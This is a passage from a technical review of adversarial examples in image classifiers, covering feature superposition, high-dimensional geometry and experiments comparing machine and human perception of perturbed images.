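Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement for a single perturbation. They train several more copies of the model (they used four) with the same procedure but different random starts, and average the copies' output probabilities. They then compare the average output for the original image with that for the perturbed one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score is this distance divided by the typical distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. If a perturbation from "cat" to "dog" moves the copies' average output by 0.06, and real cats and dogs are typically 0.60 apart, the score is 0.1. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as real images of the two classes typically differ. A score near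 0 suggests a quirk of the attacked model, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no extra models. If the model was trained on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images, researchers can apply the same alterations to the perturbed image and see whether the model still assigns it the target class. For ordinary PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 16 grey levels, the model still assigned the target class to 95.1% of the altered images. For perturbations made to mislead only one model, it assigned the target class to 3.9% and the original class to 85.7%.

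These scores depend on the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues found that a sizeable share of successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly used features of the data. The smallest perturbation, which produces the closest misclassified input, is therefore more likely than a larger one to be an accident. But a low score can also mean that the input has barely crossed one model's boundary and that the copies' boundaries lie slightly further on. Lengthening the perturbation by a factor of two or three and measuring again can separate these cases. If the copies' predictions begin to move towards the same wrong class, the pattern is probably shared.

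The result also suggests what to repair. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, protects mainly against bugs. Adversarial training also protected against bugs, and it forced attacks to use a larger perturbation budget, about 32 grey levels on CIFAR-10, to exploit features of the data.

All these copies share a training method, so a high score could reflect either a pattern in the data or an artefact. Adding models with other architectures and, if possible, models trained without labels, as Li and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two. The score is also less informative when training runs differ a lot in performance, because the copies may then disagree for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

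To find out how much a model's accuracy depends on non-robust features overall, you can discourage it from using them and see what it loses. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) does this for medical images with the loss

L(x, y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where f(x) now stands for the model's output probabilities and KL measures how far a PGD perturbation δ moves them. A larger β penalises sensitivity more heavily. Any fall in accuracy is only a rough guide, because this kind of training can also make a model ignore changes that matter.

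With enough computing power, you can repeat the shifted-label experiment on your own data. You would perturb every training image towards the next class, label it with that class, train a new model on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels. Nakkiran's attack is a useful control because its perturbations are designed to carry no shared features. If a model learns just as much from those perturbations, the information is coming from something other than shared features.

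## Tracing a perturbation to how the model represents its classes

Testing a perturbation on retrained copies shows whether other networks respond to it, but not why changing these particular pixels raises the score for "dog". To explain that, you have to look at how the network represents what it has detected. Some researchers trace adversarial examples to overlap between the directions a network uses for different features, and others to the shape of the regions of input space it assigns to each class.

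### Interference between features

A layer with m units turns an input into m numbers, its activations h. Researchers often assume that the layer represents each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of these activations. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input and vᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1, then

h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Later layers can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

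vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The sum on the right is called interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions. A network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires, for superposition, that a single decoder can still recover each feature to a given accuracy.

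Superposition causes little interference on ordinary inputs if each feature is usually absent. With three other features active at strength 1 and overlaps of 0.1, the interference is at most 0.3, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove it. But an attacker can combine features in ways that ordinary inputs never do, raising every feature whose direction overlaps positively with vⱼ and lowering every feature whose direction overlaps negatively. All the terms of the sum then have the same sign, so a hundred changes of size 0.05, each with an overlap of size 0.1, add 0.5 to the readout. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels.

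When the feature strengths change by a fixed ℓ2 length, readout j can move by at most an amount proportional to the square root of Σᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)², where the sum now includes feature j itself. The sum is 1 if the features don't overlap, and n/m if n features are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions. So if 100 features share 20 dimensions, a perturbation of the same length can move each readout √5, or about 2.2, times as far as it could without overlap.

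A small classifier shows how this leads to a wrong answer. Let the input be a list of the evidence for three classes, (x_A, x_B, x_C), and let the true class be the one with the most evidence. The network has only two units in its hidden layer and uses the directions

v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), v_C = (−0.71, 0.71)

Each class's score is the projection of h onto its direction. For the input (1, 0.6, 0), the scores are 1, 0.6 and −0.28, and the network correctly answers A. Its lead over B is

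x_A − x_B − 1.41x_C

The shortest perturbation that closes this gap of 0.4 is (−0.1, 0.1, 0.14), with a length of 0.2. It moves the input to (0.9, 0.7, 0.14), where A and B both score 0.8. Slightly further in the same direction, the network answers B, although A still has the most evidence. Lowering the evidence for A closed 0.1 of the gap, and raising the evidence for B closed another 0.1. The remaining 0.2, half of the gap, was closed by raising the evidence for C, which is neither the original answer nor the new one. If the network had three units and its class directions were at right angles, A's lead over B would be x_A − x_B, and the network could switch from A to B only when the true class also switched.

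### Changing the amount of superposition

The idea that superposition causes adversarial examples comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The paper reported that, in very small networks, vulnerability to these examples rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

A correlation like that could also arise because a network that learns more features gives an attacker more to exploit, whether or not the features overlap. The measure of superposition, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, is also open to doubt. It counts features correctly only if each represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1. In many other ReLU networks, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple the measure without changing any predicted class. The toy networks avoid this problem because they encode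 and decode features with the same weights, so the scale of the weights matters.

Gorton and Lewis went beyond correlation by intervening on these toy networks. Each network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks to reconstruct their inputs, using data that ranged from every feature always being present to each being present 10% of the time. These networks have no classes, so an attack tries to make the reconstruction worse, with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but a likely reason is that each feature then interferes with only one other, and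 the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes most of it.

Changing how often features appear also changes the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should if anything make a network harder to attack, because fewer ReLU units are active to pass a gradient. They also tested the reverse effect, of robustness on superposition, by adversarially training networks on the same data. This reduced the number of features per dimension and, in the pair of networks they show in detail, halved the average interference. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

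In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops its non-robust features. Elimadi repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, the ordinarily trained network dropped none. But the set-up makes this outcome very likely. The attack's budget is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker can therefore always outweigh a weak feature, and ignoring that feature adds very little to the reconstruction error.

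Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. When all the autoencoders were allowed the same number of directions, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis read the lower error as less superposition and say they can't think of another way robustness could produce it. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

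In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated an average of 126 learned directions, compared with 128 for images altered by the fast gradient sign method and 351 for images altered by PGD. The PGD figure is consistent with an attack that works through interference, which should activate many extra features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might use more directions for any sufficiently unusual input.

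Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders and got a different result. They calculate each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number of features, F, is 4 for four features with equal shares, and about 2.6 for shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing F by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. But in small networks that had to separate only two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, up to twofold. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by as much as 60%. With adversarial training, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost up to half of its effective features in the early layers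 and gained up to four times as many in the deep ones. Wider networks gained more features.

Bereska and colleagues caution that F depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is better for comparing networks than for counting features. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network becomes robust by representing fewer features. Huang and colleagues also found in 2022 that deep and narrow networks are harder to fool than shallow and wide ones, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow layers pack features more tightly. A defender of the superposition explanation could reply that two networks with the same number of units and the same features may have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. One objection to this reply is that each layer has to carry the information on its own, and a narrow layer has fewer units to do it.

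### Predicting the perturbation

How tightly features are packed doesn't determine which perturbation will work. In the three-class example, if v_C were (0.71, 0.71), it would overlap equally with A and B, so raising the evidence for C would add the same amount to both scores. An attack from A to B would therefore not change the evidence for C, even though the network would still have three features in two dimensions.

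Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, turn this observation into a formula. If the network multiplies the input by a matrix, vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves the hidden layer, and w_c is the direction along which the network reads class c, then the ℓ2 perturbation that raises B's score over A's the most has

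δᵢ ∝ vᵢ·(w_B − w_A)

In the example, this gives −1, 1 and 1.41 for the three inputs, the same proportions as (−0.1, 0.1, 0.14).

They tested it on networks with a task much like the example, where several inputs provide evidence for each class and the class with the largest total is correct. They could therefore recompute the true class after every attack and discard any perturbation that changed it. The average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations and the predicted ones was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. The result for Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is more informative.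 Its perturbations had a similarity of 0.55 to the predicted ones in the largest network.

Experiments that varied the number of dimensions provide better evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of the 1,000 attacks attempted at each budget produced an adversarial example. With 2 dimensions, raising the number of classes from 2 to 8 lowered robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%. A network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while one with 6 classes in 2 dimensions had 31.0%, which is evidence against the idea that more features simply give an attacker more to exploit.

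The same geometry can explain why some adversarial examples transfer and others do not. The formula depends only on the angles between directions and on their lengths, so if one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same perturbation works best on both. Stevinson and colleagues used the training data to control how similar the arrangements were. With seven classes in two dimensions, they trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data:

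- When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the evidence for certain pairs of classes appeared together, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to appear together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggested that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks have learned the same fragile patterns. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, networks can share a weakness because correlations in the data pushed them towards the same overlaps. The perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool only one copy would then exploit overlaps that the other copies do not share, but Stevinson and colleagues did not test this.

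For real images, they trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they compared two values for every other class c. The first estimates how much the perturbation moves c's score, using the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. The second is the interference w_c·(w_t − w_s), which depends only on the final weights. They excluded s and t because those would match trivially. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, 0.59 with 5, and 0.16 with 10, where every class could have its own direction. In one example, a perturbation that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", consistent with the interference values.

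Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. Every class score is a projection of the narrow layer's activations, so the first list measures how far the perturbation moves those activations along each class's direction. A high correlation means the attack moves them roughly along w_t − w_s, as any efficient attack on those two scores would. We learn little from it about how the earlier layers turn a faint pattern of pixels into that movement.

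Another of their measurements suggests that interference in the last layer is not the main weakness of these networks. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 2 grey levels rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. As a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, that is a fall from 20% to 15%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve, so Stevinson and colleagues cite the small gain under attack as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of too little capacity. That seems right, but if overlap between classes were what made the networks fragile, removing most of it should also have made them harder to attack. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, where nobody has labels for them.

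Overlap can also appear without an inserted layer. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, in an ordinary vision transformer. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in its representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The toy networks support the claim that it is sufficient. To assess the claim that it isn't necessary, it helps to look at a network with enough units to represent its task exactly.

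### Rare errors close to almost every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, gave networks a task in which the true class of every input is known. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network must classify which sphere the point is on. Their attack moves a point along its own sphere, so the true class cannot change and the result is always an input that the data could have contained.

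A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Such errors can be extremely rare and still be close to almost everything because of how area is distributed on a sphere in many dimensions. Any one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they all lie together in a cap around one pole. To cover a share μ of the sphere, however, the cap has to reach down to a height of about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n above the equator, and most points lie near the equator.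 Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error cannot be much more than

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n

however the classifier works. (Ford and colleagues later applied the same kind of argument to errors in Gaussian noise.) With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double it, a classifier would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different architectures, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit.

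One of the architectures shows how the errors arise. Its hidden units square their inputs, so after a suitable rotation of the input to coordinates zᵢ, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

The classifier is perfect if every αᵢ is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. On a typical point of the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is roughly the average of the αᵢ. If that average is 0.8, the answer is correct even if many individual values are wrong. But suppose that one αᵢ is 1.2. An attacker who moves a point towards that axis can raise the sum above 1, and the network then assigns the point to the outer sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million examples, 325 of the 500 values were outside the permitted range, with an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 394 wrong values and a rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

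With unlimited training data, the network reached a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started it from a different perfect solution, the network was no longer perfect within 1,000 steps, because further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss. The network has 1,000 hidden units for 500 inputs and can represent the correct boundary exactly, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain its vulnerability.

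The limit on distance depends on the data covering the whole sphere evenly. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives examples, also on a sphere, in which each class occupies only a small region and a classifier can be quite robust. Photographs of cats are probably more like these examples than like data spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

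### How much of the input space looks like a cat to the network

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is to blame, but they look at the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class instead of the dimension of the data. The images that they push from random noise past 90% confidence serve as a sample of that region. The measure that gave about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for photographs, is the participation ratio,

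(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network.

They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image, including photographs of other classes. This would fit Paiton and colleagues' finding of a nearby boundary in dozens of perpendicular directions. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels moves the image only 1.7. The simplified model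 therefore shows that the region gets closer as its dimension rises, but it doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The more robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and random noise tended to be further from their confident regions. However, one network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. Samples looked like recognisable animals only for a few classes in the most robust networks, such as a deer class with a ratio of 80.

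Sampling by gradient ascent from noise can't establish everything they conclude from it. For any network whose probabilities vary smoothly, the confident region has all 3,072 dimensions in the usual geometric sense, because if an image has a 95% probability of "cat", every sufficiently similar image is also above 90%. This also holds for the most robust network, so the participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, not the region's dimension.

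The samples' spread may also come mostly from the noise. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples, and the same number of pure noise images would give an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063. If an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to a noise image to classify it confidently as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise, and we would expect a ratio of about 3,060. The ratio would then show that nearly any noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat. This is adversarial vulnerability measured from noise instead of photographs, not an independent cause of it.

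The correlation with robustness has the same problem. Images have to move further to reach 90% on a robust network, which gives them more opportunity to acquire a shared pattern, so their variation becomes concentrated in fewer directions. Low participation ratios could therefore be a consequence of robustness. The sampling also doesn't pick points evenly from the region, so it can't be used to estimate how many such images there are. A better test would keep moving each sample around inside the region until it no longer resembled its starting noise before measuring the spread.

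A control experiment points the same way. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the samples for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish had about the same participation ratio, over 135,000 out of 150,528. The measure seems to say little about what the network has learned about bedrooms. (Salvatore and colleagues avoided networks with gradient masking, and the search failed for one class in each of two other networks.)

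### Where the explanations disagree

Widening a network's layers would help to distinguish these explanations. If interference determines the distance to the closest misclassified input, that distance should grow once the features have enough room, even if the error rate stays the same. If the error rate determines it, as on the spheres, extra room should increase the distance only by reducing errors. The vision transformers with the widened last layer fit neither explanation well, since they had less overlap between classes and far fewer errors but were hardly any more accurate under attack. Repeating that experiment with every layer widened would be a fairer test of interference.

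The explanations also differ in what they predict about a particular perturbation. The sphere result limits the average distance to the nearest error but doesn't locate it, and the spread of a class region doesn't identify which pixels to change. Neither can predict whether a perturbation will fool a second network with the same error rate. If interference is the cause, the perturbation should transfer when the second network has similar angles between its features. Interference also predicts which other classes' scores should rise and fall, which anyone with access to the weights can check on a single image.

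Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase the effective number of features, while Salvatore and colleagues expect it to shrink the spread of each class region. Measuring both quantities in the same networks, especially wide ones trained on easy tasks, would show which one changes with robustness when the two move in opposite directions.

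## Comparing the model's failures with human perception

When a small perturbation changes a model's answer, it may change people's answers in the same way, in which case the model hasn't made a mistake. People may also disagree about the altered image, which means it is hard for anybody to classify. Distinguishing these cases from a mistake that only the model makes requires an experiment with people, because the attack tests only the model.

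A simple experiment on a handful of images uses three groups of people. The first labels the altered images, with no time limit and the option to answer "none of these". The second labels the originals, because people misread some ordinary photographs too. The third labels control images, whose perturbations are just as large but don't fool the model. Turning the original perturbation upside down before adding it works well, since this keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. If people make more mistakes on the altered images than on the controls, they probably share some of the model's sensitivity.

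How often people agree with a model about an adversarial image can depend on the answers they are offered. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could anticipate the labels that machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and between images, and that much of it looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour. For example, people asked whether an orange blob is a basketball, a fridge or a zebra will choose the basketball for its colour, even if they don't see a basketball. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

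### From apparent noise to visible changes of shape

An ordinary network's minimal perturbation usually looks like noise, even when magnified, but adversarial training changes this. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust MNIST network with PGD, the attack turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop, and an 8 into a 3 by deleting its middle left. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the network's accuracy held up until the ℓ2 budget reached about 4, and by then the changes no longer looked like random noise.

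But the network had closer failures than those readable changes. Pintor and colleagues later found a median distance of 1.42 for this network, about a third of that budget. A readable perturbation can therefore mean that the attack missed a closer one that people can't read.

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported that the input gradients of robust networks made much more sense to people than those of ordinary ones, and that perturbations which fooled robust networks contained visible features of the target class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Starting from a photograph, a few directions in the input space lead to other plausible photographs, with a longer ear or warmer light, while most lead to images that no camera would produce. Researchers call the set of plausible images the data manifold.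 Let g be the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels, and split it into a part along the manifold, g_on, and a perpendicular part, g_off. If someone adds a little Gaussian noise u, the score changes by about g·u. The noise perpendicular to the manifold then accounts for a share of the average squared change equal to

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

This is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If g_on has length 3 and g_off has length 4, the share is 16/25, or 64%. If training shortens g_off to 1, the share falls to 10%. So if a model hardly responds to noise off the manifold, its gradient must point almost along the manifold, and a small step along that gradient leads to another plausible image.

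Robust training penalises sensitivity equally in all directions, but it shrinks g_off more than g_on because a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Srinivas and colleagues consider a method that adds the penalty λ‖g‖² to the classification loss. This penalty is the sum of λ‖g_on‖² and λ‖g_off‖². Shrinking either component lowers the penalty, but only shrinking g_on makes the network's classifications worse.

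They tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different robust training methods and strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. With little robust training, the networks responded more to random changes off the manifold than along it. As the training became stronger, the response off the manifold fell steadily while the response along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the response along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

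Srinivas and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction that makes an image more probable according to a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The similarity rose with robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. So a model can be too robust to have readable gradients, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that robust networks can ignore changes that matter. (The similarity score came from another network, not from people.)

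The assumption that g_off is useless is weak. Ilyas and colleagues showed that faint patterns help networks classify ordinary photographs, and an autoencoder may well discard such patterns when it compresses an image. If so, some of what Srinivas and colleagues measured as sensitivity off the manifold was sensitivity to useful patterns, and losing it would make the network worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports a related link between the robustness of networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and explanations that match human reasoning.

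### Readable patterns from ordinary networks

A model may not need robust training for its perturbations to be readable. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) argue that a perturbation made for one image mostly reflects the peculiarities of that image. They therefore searched for a single perturbation that pushes many images towards the same class. They drew 256 random ImageNet photographs from classes other than the target and followed the average gradient over small batches of them, giving extra weight to one "seed" image. They limited the perturbation to an ℓ2 length of 10, which is a typical change of 6 or 7 grey levels per value in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and stopped when the average probability of the target class reached 80%.

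They then refined the result by passing the perturbation itself through the network's convolutional layers, keeping and amplifying the regions that strongly activated those layers, and resuming the search. For VGG-16, an ordinary ImageNet network, this produced patterns that resembled the target, such as the shapes of nails or centipedes. Different seeds gave different patterns for the same class. Three other ordinary architectures also produced recognisable patterns.

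Jalwana and colleagues conclude that this "drastically" weakens the argument that ordinary networks are misaligned with human perception. It does show that these networks have learned something about the shape of a nail. But a pattern that has to work on hundreds of unrelated photographs can't rely on details of any one of them, so the search favours large, distinctive features. The minimal perturbation for a single image only has to work on that image, so it can still consist of something people would never notice. Jalwana and colleagues also chose the 80% threshold because it made the patterns visually clear, and they judged the results by eye instead of testing them on people.

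### What small perturbations do to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made perturbations that misled ten networks at once, reasoning that a pattern that works on many networks is more likely to work on people. They also added a layer in front of the networks to blur the outer parts of an image, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 grey levels, enough to be noticeable. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt further processing, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

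Most participants were less accurate on the perturbed images than on control images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. This was true of 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. To check whether the perturbations did more than degrade the image, Elsayed and colleagues also showed images for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the target class more often than chance in all three groups.

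Were these real mistakes, or had the true class changed? Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class, so they count the hurried answers as mistakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, checked this for cats and dogs. Without a time limit, people got 13.5% of the perturbed images wrong and 8.9% of the controls. Some of the effect could therefore come from perturbations that hide important details. (Their account of the brief-viewing experiment has the same numbers of participants as the 2018 paper, so it is probably the same data and not a replication.)

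They then designed experiments that did not need a time limit or large perturbations. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the copy that looked more like a given class. In the most convincing version, they perturbed one copy of a photograph of an omelette, for example, towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy would not produce the right answer to both questions.

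Across three such experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants chose the copy that the networks favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation but was measurable even at 2 grey levels. At that size, in the version with two target classes, people's choices matched the perturbation's target on 52% of trials, while those of a network not used to create the perturbation matched on 85.3%. If a perturbation either decides a choice or leaves it to chance, then it decided about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's. People therefore respond to the patterns that mislead networks, but too weakly for this shared sensitivity to excuse the network's errors.

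Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a network that uses self-attention, the mechanism in transformers. When people saw one of each, they tended to find the self-attention version more like the target class. But when each kind was tested separately, the difference in their influence on people was too small to be statistically reliable. The self-attention network's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. When shape and texture conflicted, both networks classified images by texture more often than by shape, but the self-attention network used shape somewhat more often (46.9% against 41.7%).

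### The changes that robust networks find

Those networks were mostly ordinary ones. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) designed the perturbations with adversarially trained networks and got far larger effects. They ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on versions trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 and 10, with budgets up to and beyond 30. A perturbation of length 30 typically changes each value by about 20 grey levels. That is easily visible, but random noise of this size doesn't affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal classes.

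At a budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, did not change the answers. The targeted attack also worked when it started from photographs collected on the internet (55%) or from pure noise (70%).

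Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "wormholes", because a short path leads from one human category to a very different one. They found little difference between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the answers do not seem to result from haste. In many of these images, the perturbation has drawn a different animal within a small ℓ2 budget, and a network is right to change its answer. But participants could not answer "none of these" or "part dog, part bird", so the 90% must include some images that had merely stopped looking like the original animal.

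For the study of closest failures, the size of the perturbation matters more than the 90% figure. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start. Disrupting people's answers as often as the network's typically took a perturbation about twice as large. A perturbation can therefore fool the robust network while most people still see the original animal. The network's closest changes of answer are often mistakes that people don't share, although its most distant ones agree well with human vision.

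### Images on which two models disagree

All of these experiments begin with a photograph and assume that its label stays correct for every image within some distance of it. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) avoids that assumption by searching for an image that two models classify differently. Whatever the image shows, at least one model must be wrong, and people decide which.

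Suppose that model A should answer a and model B should answer b. Each model gives every class its own probability, and these need not add up to 1, because an image might contain several objects or none. The search raises the score

c(x) = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

by gradient ascent, usually from random noise. Say that A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "3", while B gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.3 to "7". The four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.7. The minimum makes the search work on the weakest part of the disagreement, here B's remaining probability for "7". Golan and colleagues set 0.75 as the level at which an image counts as controversial.

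They made such images for every pair of nine MNIST models. Thirty people then viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test images, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images were usually meaningless to people, which counts against both models. The "analysis by synthesis" model gave the answers that correlated best with people's. It learns to generate each digit and picks the class that best accounts for the image. A network adversarially trained under ℓ2 came fourth, ahead of all the ordinary classifiers.

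In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with seven models and 60 people, the model that best predicted people's answers was a network that learned both to classify images and to judge which images are probable. Two adversarially trained networks came next, and on the controversial images alone they did not differ significantly from the best model. None of the models in either experiment predicted a person's answers as well as the average of the other people's answers did.

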